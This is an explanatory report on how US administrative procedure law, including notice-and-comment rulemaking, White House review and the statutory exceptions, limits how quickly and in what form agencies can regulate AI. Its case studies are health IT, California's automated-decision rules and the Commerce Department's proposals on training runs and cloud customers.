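# How administrative procedure law constrains the speed and form of AI rulemaking

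## What is administrative procedure law, and what does it govern in AI policy?

Administrative procedure law governs how government agencies make decisions, including what notice they must give, whom they must hear, what reasons they must publish, and on what grounds a court can overturn the result. The main such law in the United States is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed on June 11, 1946, after several years of study of how federal agencies worked. The APA has no special provisions for artificial intelligence, so an agency that wants to regulate AI developers follows the same steps as one that regulates pesticides or truck brakes. Those steps matter most when a government turns a broad law or a policy announcement into a duty that a particular company has to meet.

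### Agencies and delegated power

An agency is a part of government with authority to act in its own name, such as the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The statutory definition, printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers "each authority of the Government of the United States" but excludes Congress, the courts and the governments of the territories. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that it also excludes the President. A president can therefore sign an executive order on AI without seeking public comment, though such an order mostly directs agencies to use powers they already hold.

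Those powers come from the legislature. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute", along with the statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power. Congress must also supply what the courts call an intelligible principle to guide the agency's choices. If no statute lets the Commerce Department demand information from AI developers, even a perfectly run comment process cannot give it that power. Where the statute is unclear, courts give the agency's own reading less weight than they did before 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

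Congress delegates largely because agencies have technical staff who can work out details that legislators cannot. The usual complaint is that the people who write the rules answer to voters only indirectly. Congress can respond by drafting statutes more precisely, and it keeps the power to amend the statute, cut off funding or overturn a rule by joint resolution (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026). The President also has some control over agencies, and has had more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of "independent" agencies such as the FTC from dismissal without cause (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, *Summer 2026 Update*, casebook supplement, 2026).

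### One requirement in five forms

Suppose federal officials want to know who is building the most powerful AI models, so they decide to require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to report the training run to the Commerce Department within 30 days. A training run is the computation that fits a model to its data, and the number of operations roughly measures its scale. The officials could issue this requirement, word for word, in five forms.

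| Form | Whom it binds | Whom officials must hear first | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer the text covers | Nobody | A developer it injures, on constitutional grounds |
| Legislative rule | Every developer the text covers | Anyone who wants to comment | Anyone the final rule injures |
| Order | The company it names | The company, if a statute calls for a hearing; otherwise often nobody | Chiefly the company, once the order is final |
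| Guidance | Nobody, in law | Nobody | Usually nobody until the agency acts on it |
| Contract term | The vendor that signs | Nobody under the APA | The vendor or a rival bidder, under procurement and contract law |

A statute needs a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Committees usually hold hearings, but no developer has a right to one. A court will not ask whether Congress studied the evidence on training runs or explained why it chose 10²⁶. A developer that objects to the reporting duty has to argue that it violates the Constitution, for instance by compelling speech.

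Most of the APA's rulemaking requirements apply to legislative rules, which are agency rules that bind the public with the force of law. Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the steps for issuing one. The Commerce Department would publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority and giving either the proposed terms or the issues involved. Since 2023, the notice has also had to link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. Interested persons could then send in data, views or arguments. After considering them, the department would publish the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Lawyers call this process notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency that uses it successfully "stands in the place of Congress and makes law", in the words of a 1987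 appeals court opinion quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

Courts can review how agencies use that power. Anyone aggrieved by final agency action, meaning a decision that is complete and has legal consequences, can generally sue. Judges can set a rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. They can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. If Congress had told the Commerce Department to write the reporting rule, for example, someone harmed by an unreasonable delay could sue to make the department write it.

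An order applies to one company. Under the APA, agencies issue orders through adjudication, the process of deciding a particular party's rights or duties, which includes licensing decisions. Some statutes require the agency to base its decision on the record of a formal hearing. The agency must then tell the company what law and facts it relies on, and let the company answer before an official who may not privately consult anyone about the disputed facts. Most orders don't involve these procedures. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a chapter of the sourcebook published by the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies agency procedure, describes informal adjudication as the most common form of government action and says the APA prescribes "virtually no procedures" for it. With the right statutory power, the Commerce Department could send one developer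 a letter this week ordering it to report its runs.

The distinction between orders and rules is unclear, though. The APA defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect", and a command to one developer to report all its future runs also has future effect. ACUS traces the words "or particular" to matters such as rate-setting, which Congress apparently wanted to keep under the looser rulemaking procedures. If a court treated the letter as a rule, the department could serve notice on the company directly instead of publishing it, but would still have to give the company a chance to comment unless an exemption applied.

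Guidance creates no new duty. The department might announce that it reads an existing record-keeping law as covering large training runs, or that its inspectors will give credit to developers that report voluntarily. Congress exempted both kinds of statement from notice and comment. If the department later took action against a developer that had not reported, it would have to prove a breach of the underlying law, not just of the guidance. Since guidance creates no new duty, courts tend to dismiss suits that challenge it alone, with exceptions where an agency treats it as binding in practice.

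An agency that pays for access to a model can also make reporting a condition of the contract. The condition binds only vendors that agree to it, so it does not reach developers that sell nothing to the government. A vendor that breaks it usually faces loss of the contract or a claim for breach. Section 553 exempts matters relating to contracts from notice and comment, although separate procurement law requires advance notice of many standard clauses. Agencies may still invite comments on exempt rules, and ACUS notes that many routinely do so for some kinds.

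Of the forms an agency can use, only the legislative rule both binds the whole industry and comes with a general right under the APA to be heard beforehand. An official in a hurry has reason to consider the other forms, each of which is faster but has less reach or legal force.

### The American, European and British systems

In the United States, Congress delegates power to agencies by statute, and agencies use it mainly through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Federal courts then review both an agency's authority and its reasons.

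In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) pass the main law, such as the AI Act of 2024. They can empower the European Commission to fill in details through delegated acts, which either of them can block, and implementing acts, which usually go first to a committee of national officials. The EU has no general counterpart to the APA, so the Commission follows procedures set by the treaties, the law that empowers it to act, and its own consultation rules. The EU courts can annul these acts.

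In the United Kingdom, ministers make most secondary legislation as statutory instruments, under powers in an Act of Parliament. Parliament can accept or reject an instrument but can hardly ever amend it. Ministers must consult only when the particular Act or judge-made principles of fairness require it, because no general statute does. Courts can quash an instrument if it exceeds the Act or if ministers ignored a duty to consult.

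### The purposes of procedure

The APA's drafters intended from the start that the public would take part in rulemaking. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), written within about a year of the law and still the main guide to its intent, describes the rulemaking section as a guarantee of that participation. There are several reasons to want the public involved, and each applies to the training-run rule.

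One purpose of notice and comment is to give agencies information they lack. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) list scientists, regulated firms, community groups and states among those who can provide it. They are critics of the current administration's shortcuts, but this part of their account is conventional. AI developers, for example, know how they count operations and whether a model trained in several stages amounts to one run or four. Officials who guessed might write a threshold that a company could avoid by splitting its work.

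Fairness is a separate reason to take comments, and it applies even if the agency learns nothing from them. A university laboratory that has to file the same report as a company with a compliance department should be able to object before the requirement binds it. The Supreme Court linked the two reasons in a 1969 labor case, *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon*, when it said the rulemaking provisions were designed to assure "fairness and mature consideration".

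Publication also makes agencies more accountable. The notice must cite the legal authority for the proposal, so members of Congress, reporters and rival agencies can check whether the Commerce Department has the power it is using while the rule can still be stopped. The agency must also answer significant comments, so it has to give a public reason for choosing, for example, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations over 10²⁵. A court can later review that reason and find it inadequate.

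The APA itself accounts for little of the time rulemaking takes. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. With the 30-day wait after the final rule is published, the minimum from proposal to effect is about two months. That excludes the time needed to draft the proposal and to read and answer comments, as well as steps that Congress and successive presidents have added. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before they are proposed and again before they are final, and the most economically important ones need a cost-benefit analysis. President Trump has added a "ten-for-one" policy, under which agencies look for ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped judges from adding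 procedures of their own, but that decision does not restrain Congress or the president. A simple rule takes months, and a major one often takes years.

### Why speed matters for AI

AI models change a good deal over such periods. METR, a research organization that tests them, tracks their progress by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

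In August 2025, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Nine months later, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In METR's capability update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Officials who proposed a major rule in August 2025, based on the best models of that month, could easily still have been working on it when METR posted its warning.

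The comparison is limited because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, chooses ones that a computer can score, and expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. A longer horizon also doesn't directly measure danger or how fast a given rule goes out of date. The reporting duty in the example depends on the scale of computation, which the horizon doesn't measure, so it might go out of date fairly slowly. A rule that named particular abilities, or required particular tests for them, would probably go out of date much faster.

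Revising a rule also takes time. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that the APA's procedures apply to amending or repealing a rule as well as to making one. If the Commerce Department found after a year that 10²⁶ operations was the wrong threshold, it would ordinarily have to publish a new proposal, take comments and answer them before changing it.

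## How long does it take to make an AI rule by notice and comment?

In theory, an agency can take a minor rule from proposal to legal effect in about 60 days, but that figure leaves out most of the work. The federal health department took almost nine months to turn its proposal on AI in medical-record software into a final rule. California's privacy agency took ten months for its rules on automated decisions, after almost two years of preliminary drafts and meetings. Two Commerce Department proposals on AI stalled after their comment periods closed. Some of these delays had little to do with procedure.

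### The steps of section 553

The legal timeline starts when the agency publishes its proposal, but officials have usually done much of the work by then. Since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), courts have expected agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposal so that commenters can criticize them. If the Commerce Department based a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a study linking that scale to dangerous abilities, it would have to find or commission the study before proposing the rule, then release it in time for comment.

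The agency must then take written comments, but the statute lets it decide whether to hear people in person as well. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866, which still governs White House review of rules, recommends at least 60 days for comments in most cases.

Answering the comments usually takes longer than collecting them. The statute requires a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and courts have expanded that requirement considerably. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that an agency must respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a problem that could require a change to the rule. The Commerce Department could ignore a comment from a developer that simply dislikes regulation, but it would have to answer one that showed, with figures, how a company could split a training run to stay under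 the threshold. Officials can't be sure which unanswered comment a judge will later fault, so they have reason to answer almost all of them.

The agency may change its mind after reading the comments, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which means that interested people should have been able to foresee the change. If the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and asked whether 10²⁵ would be better, it could probably adopt the lower number. If it added a duty to let government staff test each model before release, developers could fairly complain that they had no warning, and the department would need to publish the new idea and take comments again. Agencies can protect themselves by listing many alternatives in the proposal, but that works less well when the technology changes in a way nobody listed. For example, if developers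 began to get most of their gains from computation at the time of use instead of during training, an agency halfway through a rule about training runs would have to finish a rule that didn't address the change or publish a new proposal and take comments again.

According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 5, §553*, the 30-day wait after final publication does not apply to rules that ease a restriction, to interpretations and policy statements, or to cases where the agency finds good cause to move faster.

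### Steps added by presidents and Congress

The 1993 order gives the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, 90 days for each of its two reviews of a significant rule. The budget director can extend a review by 30 days, and the head of the agency writing the rule can ask for longer. During the review, OIRA sends the draft to other departments, and the agency then has to settle their objections.

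Some drafts are withdrawn before they become rules. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew one that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The public learned of this from a change on the budget office's website, which gave no reason. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows such notices, could not explain the withdrawal either but speculated that a revised version would come soon.

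Until February 2025, independent agencies such as the FTC did not have to send their rules to OIRA. Executive Order 14215 then extended that requirement to them, so a significant FTC rule on AI would now go through both reviews.

Agencies must also estimate costs and benefits for rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more. The benefits of AI rules can be hard to estimate. An economist can price the hours a company spends filling in a form. The form may help officials notice a dangerous model some months earlier, but nobody has a good estimate of what that is worth. The 1993 order allows agencies to describe such benefits in words, though they still have to write and defend the analysis.

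The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The Office of Management and Budget must approve the questions, and it has 60 days from publication of a proposed rule to comment on them. Without a valid approval number, the agency cannot penalize anyone for not answering.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to study a rule's effect on small businesses and consider less burdensome alternatives, unless they certify that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of those businesses. A duty on cloud companies would affect many more small firms than a duty to report the largest training runs, which would affect few. i2Coalition, an industry group that responded to one of the Commerce Department's AI proposals in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), has mostly small and medium-sized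 members.

A rule that removes duties needs this paperwork too. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, cut back its certification program for medical-record software in a rule called HTI-5. The published rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), has separate sections on information collection, costs and benefits, small businesses, state powers, and unfunded mandates.

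ONC justified the rule partly by citing Executive Order 14192, which set the ten-for-one policy in January 2025 and required the total cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025 to be well below zero. Under the policy, an agency that wants to regulate AI has to find existing rules to repeal, and repealing them usually takes notice and comment too. The order exempts rules on national security and foreign affairs, so a reporting requirement based on defense needs could escape the policy, but a similar one based on consumer protection could not.

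The last requirement comes from the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. A major rule, generally one with an annual effect of $100 million or more, must wait 60 days. The department published HTI-5, a major rule, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, apart from a few amendments that start on January 1, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The department could have skipped the APA's 30-day wait because HTI-5 eases restrictions, but it could not skip the 60-day wait.

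During the waiting period and for some time after it, Congress can cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which requires the President's signature or a veto override. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority because it can't be filibustered. If Congress cancels the rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a later statute allows it. If an agency sends a rule to Congress during roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new chance to cancel it. In an election year that period tends to begin in the summer, so an administration that expects to lose power has an unofficial deadline months before it leaves office.

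### The legal minimum in days

The table adds up the required waits for two rules. The second is a major rule that also involves collecting information from companies. An expensive version of the training-run duty would be one example.

| Step | Minor rule | Major rule with a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA review of the proposal | None | 0 to 90 days |
| Comments | 30 days, by custom | 60 days, the budget office's time to comment on the questions |
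| OIRA review of the final rule | None | 0 to 90 days |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days | 60 days |
| **Total** | **60 days** | **120 to 300 days** |

These totals allow no time for research, drafting or answering comments. In the slowest version of the major rule, 150 days pass between publication of the proposal and the final rule, but HTI-5 took about 300. So even if OIRA used its full 90 days, ONC and the rest of the department spent about five months on other work after comments closed.

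### Measured durations and the ossification debate

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO examined 16 rules at four agencies and found that they took an average of about four years from the start of work to final publication. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14. Sixteen hand-picked rules can't give a reliable average for the government, but they show how widely durations vary. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO found that 58 standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts attributed the long timelines to added procedures, changing priorities and the high standard of proof that courts apply to that agency.

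Legal scholars call this problem ossification. In the best-known account, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), McGarity argued that court review, White House review and required analyses had together made rulemaking so slow and risky that agencies avoided it. They turned to guidance and case-by-case orders instead, and they left outdated rules in place because changing them meant repeating the process. Mashaw and Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) had already described how the federal auto safety agency shifted much of its effort from setting standards to ordering recalls after courts struck down some of its early rules.

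The ossification thesis drew mostly on histories of particular agencies. Yackee and Yackee tested it with larger data sets. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned and pending rules (described in Federal Register, *Introduction to the Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda*, 2024). It modeled how likely a pending rule was to become final at each point in its life, depending on which procedures applied. Extra procedures did not generally slow rules down. Some were associated with faster completion, though that association weakened and could reverse the longer a proceeding lasted. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the growth of procedure in the 1970s. The department kept issuing many rules, often quickly, and Yackee and Yackee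 judged the evidence for serious or widespread ossification to be weak.

Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the Interior Department was a poor place to test McGarity's argument, because most of its rules are routine and the argument concerns expensive and controversial ones. Both tests also covered only rules that agencies proposed, so they could not count the rules that agencies never started, which would be the main damage if McGarity is right.

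These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the Yackees' data include many small rules, while GAO chose substantial ones and started counting earlier. The timeline for a routine update to a form for AI developers would probably be close to that of the Yackees' typical rule, while the timeline for a costly rule that large companies oppose would probably be closer to what GAO found.

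Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, found that agencies also time rules according to politics. They hold a rule back when the President, Congress or the courts look hostile, and hurry when conditions are good. A long gap between proposal and final rule may therefore reflect a choice to wait as well as procedural requirements.

### Four AI rules

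The table divides the history of four AI rules into stages. The first column shows the time from the earliest public order or request for comments to the formal proposal.

| Rule | Before the proposal | Proposal to final rule | Final rule to compliance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health department, predictive tools (HTI-1) | No clear public start | 266 days | 358 days | In force since January 2025; repeal about to take effect |
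| California, automated decisions | 651 days | 304 days | 466 days | Final; duties start January 1, 2027 |
| Commerce, large training runs | 317 days | No final rule | – | Stalled since comments closed in October 2024 |
| Commerce, cloud customers | 1,105 days | No final rule | – | Stalled since comments closed in April 2024 |

Four rules are too few to show a typical duration, but the longest completed stages in the table came before the proposal or after the final rule.

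The health department's HTI-1 rule covers software that predicts things about patients, such as an alert that someone may be developing sepsis. The department published the proposal on April 18, 2023, took comments until June 20 and published the final rule on January 9, 2024. Starting in January 2025, makers of certified software had to manage the risks of each predictive tool and give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these facts, which include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The APA required only 30 days between the final rule and the start of these duties, but the department chose to give companies about a year to prepare.

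A new administration proposed to repeal the AI duties in December 2025, less than a year after they began. The repeal had to go through notice and comment and took about ten months, slightly longer than the previous administration had needed to create the duties. ONC changed a good deal of the proposal in response to comments, but still repealed the AI duties. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, while Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, counted 14 removals in the final version. ONC also postponed its proposed changes to the rules against information blocking, which means practices that interfere with sharing health records. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of medical-record software, had raised concerns about those changes and welcomed the postponement.

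**California's rules on automated decisions.** California's administrative procedure act differs from the federal one in several ways that affect timing. It requires at least 45 days for comments and generally gives the agency one year from the formal notice to finish the rule. A separate body, the Office of Administrative Law, then has 30 working days to check the rule for legal authority, necessity and clarity, among other things.

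The one-year limit gives an agency good reason to settle the text before giving formal notice, and the California Privacy Protection Agency spent more than 20 months doing so. Voters had told it in 2020 to adopt its regulations by July 1, 2022. The chronology in the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* begins only in February 2023, with a request for preliminary comments. The agency published a draft that November, held three public sessions in May 2024, and gave formal notice on November 22, 2024.

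The formal stage then went fairly quickly. The agency planned to close comments on January 14, 2025, but extended the period by 36 days, citing the Los Angeles wildfires. In May it published changes to the text. California law allows a second comment period as short as 15 days if changes are sufficiently related to the original text, a standard roughly similar to the logical-outgrowth test. The agency allowed 24 days. Its board adopted the rules on July 24, and the Office of Administrative Law approved them on September 22.

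The second draft was narrower than the first. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it had deleted the definition of "artificial intelligence" and dropped behavioral advertising from the uses of data that trigger a risk assessment. It also removed language about evaluating whether a human needed to be involved. It attributed the changes to public comments and "further consideration". Technology companies, business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom had lobbied during the process, according to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*. Supporters of a stricter rule could reasonably argue that the extra time mostly helped their opponents.

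The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but their requirements for businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions do not apply until a year later. In *A view from DC* on November 20, 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected these requirements to begin on January 1, 2027, almost four years after the first request for comments.

**Reports on large training runs.** The example used so far, a duty to report training runs, resembles a real proposal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the department used existing powers to question some companies directly but did not release a proposed rule until September 9, 2024. The rule would have required quarterly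 reports from companies that planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the cluster threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast links between the machines.

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, after 30 days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The department could have answered that comment easily, and might have accepted the change without a new proposal. But President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, 101 days after comments closed. FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* still showed no final rule in February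 2026.

The health department took about 200 days to go from the end of comments on HTI-1 to a published final rule. The Commerce Department would have had to work twice as fast, and the new Congress could then have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce lost most of its time in the ten months before the proposal. If it had published the proposal in January 2024, when the order called for reporting to begin, it would have had a year to finish. Section 553 contributed to that early delay because the department had to prepare a text and a justification that could withstand public comment. However, the statute's waiting periods account for little of the delay, and the change of president ended the effort.

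**Identifying cloud customers.** The oldest of the four began on January 19, 2021, when President Trump, on the last full day of his first term, ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order called for notice and comment, according to the eventual proposal (Department of Commerce, 2024). The next administration issued a preliminary request for comments in September 2021, then published nothing further for more than two years.

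Executive Order 14110 revived the project. It extended the project to foreign resellers, added a duty to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model (Arnold & Porter, 2024), and set a 90-day deadline for proposing the AI part. The department published a combined proposal on January 29, 2024, 91 days after the order. It had gone three years without a proposal, but evidently could produce one in three months when the White House made it a priority. The public had 91 days to comment, and the i2Coalition alone filed about 40 pages.

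The department had not finalized the rule by March 2025, the date of the text behind the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The AI reporting duty lost support because Trump revoked the 2023 order. But the identity checks come from his own 2021 order, which he did not revoke that day, so the revocation doesn't explain what happened to them.

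The department has since acted on part of the same problem through export controls. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other places. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The new rule replaces only some of what the 2024 proposal would have done, because it regulates the use of chips and does not require cloud companies to check every foreign customer's identity. The department issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule was published and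 took effect on the same day, November 19.

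## When may a US agency act before hearing comments?

The Commerce Department could put its November chip rule into effect on the day of publication because export-control law exempts such rules from the APA's rulemaking procedures. Agencies without a similar exemption have to rely on the exceptions in section 553. Two of these, for interpretive rules and policy statements, cover documents that don't bind the public. The others can apply to binding rules, and courts generally read them narrowly. Since 2025, the Trump administration has read them much more broadly.

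### Foreign affairs, grants and internal procedure

Section 553 lets an agency skip the proposal, the comments and the 30-day wait to the extent that a military or foreign affairs function is "involved" in a rule. Almost any rule on AI chips or models has some effect abroad, so the exemption's reach depends heavily on how courts read "involved". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), required that a rule "clearly and directly" involve activities characteristic of international relations. The federal appeals court above it, the D.C. Circuit, has applied the exemption only once, in 1994, to a rule that carried out an international agreement on truck drivers' licenses. The appeals court in New York has used a looser test, under which the exemption applies if taking comments would provoke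 "definitely undesirable international consequences", such as exposing sensitive intelligence.

In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that every federal agency's efforts to control the movement of people across US borders, and the transfer of "goods, services, data, technology, and other items", are a foreign affairs function (State Department, *Determination*, 2025, as quoted by NAFSA, an association for international education). Taken literally, that would include a rule on sending a trained AI model abroad or renting computing power to foreign customers.

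Trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* expected judges to decide for themselves what the exception covers. A former official said the notice would change little for export controls, which already have their own exemption. It could matter more for the Commerce Department office that restricts foreign technology under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The stalled proposal on cloud customers also relies on that act, but President Trump's 2021 order specifically called for notice and comment on it. The department would probably need him to change the order before it could skip those steps.

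Section 553 also exempts rules about an agency's own management and staff, and rules about "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". Federal grants and benefits pay for a large share of American research and health care, so an agency that uses this exception fully can set important policy without taking public comment. In 1971 the health department committed to taking comments on these rules anyway and to using the good cause exception sparingly, a policy known as the Richardson Waiver. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended the policy in March 2025, when the department argued that the extra procedure was costly and made it slower to adapt. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) expected a meaningful effect on public engagement, since the department issues more than 100 final rules a year. The department could now set conditions on how grant recipients use AI without taking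 comments, though HTI-5, which concerned software certification, still went through the comment process.

In December 2025, the Justice Department used the same exception to remove disparate-impact liability from its civil-rights rules for recipients of federal money. Disparate-impact liability applies to policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. The department took no comments before or after the change. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that changing the meaning of discrimination goes beyond administering grants. They had found no lawsuit against the rule by the summer of 2026.

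The exception for "agency organization, procedure, or practice" covers rules about how an agency runs itself. Since 1980 the D.C. Circuit has asked whether a rule changes the rights or interests of the people affected, or only the way they present their case to the agency. The Commerce Department could use this exception to redesign a reporting form for AI developers, but probably not to cut the time for contesting a penalty to two days, because courts treat a deadline as substantive if it is too short for people to make their case.

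### The immigration appeals case

The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts within the Justice Department, relied on both the procedural and the foreign-affairs exceptions in *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). This interim rule of February 6 cut the time for appealing most immigration judges' decisions from 30 days to 10. It also required the appeals board to dismiss every appeal unless a majority of its permanent members voted within ten days to hear it. People were filing about 400 appeals a day, so the board could have given very few of them serious attention. The office described the new procedure as more efficient and said that faster removals would help the United States work with other countries on illegal immigration.

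Judge Randolph Moss rejected both arguments on March 8, the day before the rule was due to take effect. He found the rule substantive because the new procedure would decide most appeals before they began. In 2020 the office had put a milder version through notice and comment and received 1,284 comments in 30 days. He rejected the foreign affairs argument partly because the rule applied US law to people already in the United States. He also thought the argument could exempt rules in many other fields, "from aviation to the environment". The office was collecting comments on the rule at the time, which made it hard to argue that comments would damage foreign relations.

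He vacated the presumption of dismissal, the 10-day deadline and a provision under which appellants gave up any issue missing from their first notice of appeal. He left in force the tighter schedule for written arguments and some internal changes. The office then told its judges that the 30-day deadline still applied, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The government appealed on May 8, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds To Challenge Nix Of Fast-Track Immigration Appeals Rule*. In June, *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) still described several provisions as not in effect. The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled since.

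One trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts, but it shows the difficulty with Rubio's determination. A rule carrying out an AI agreement with another country would fit the exception fairly well, but a rule requiring American developers to test their models, justified by competition with China, would look much more like the immigration rule.

### Good cause

The exception that agencies use most, known as good cause, is in section 553(b)(B) of the APA (U.S. Code, 2023). It lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds, and explains in the rule, that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), an agency that claims good cause may also avoid the Congressional Review Act's 60-day wait for major rules and the analysis of a rule's effects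 on small businesses.

"Unnecessary" covers minor or technical rules in which the public has no real interest, and cases where the agency has no choice about what to do. On April 9, 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, on the theory that comments are unnecessary if a regulation is illegal. The White House had identified ten recent Supreme Court decisions for agencies to apply, including the one that ended Chevron deference. OIRA followed with guidance in May and another memo in October, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe the series as increasingly forceful.

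The case law mostly goes against the theory. The D.C. Circuit held in *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982) that whether a regulation is defective is a question worth public comment. In *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020), it let an agency withdraw rules without comment, but a court had already found that the agency had adopted those rules improperly. An agency acting on its own reading of the law often still has a choice, such as whether to repeal a rule or narrow it. The D.C. Circuit gave the administration some help in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), where it excused a thin explanation because it agreed that the law left the agency no discretion.

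Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had used the illegality theory. The Energy Department came close to doing so in April 2025, when it repealed a definition of "showerhead" without taking public comments because the President had told it to. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost every showerhead on sale already met the old standard. A legal expert interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* saw a broader attempt to change notice-and-comment rulemaking "by fiat".

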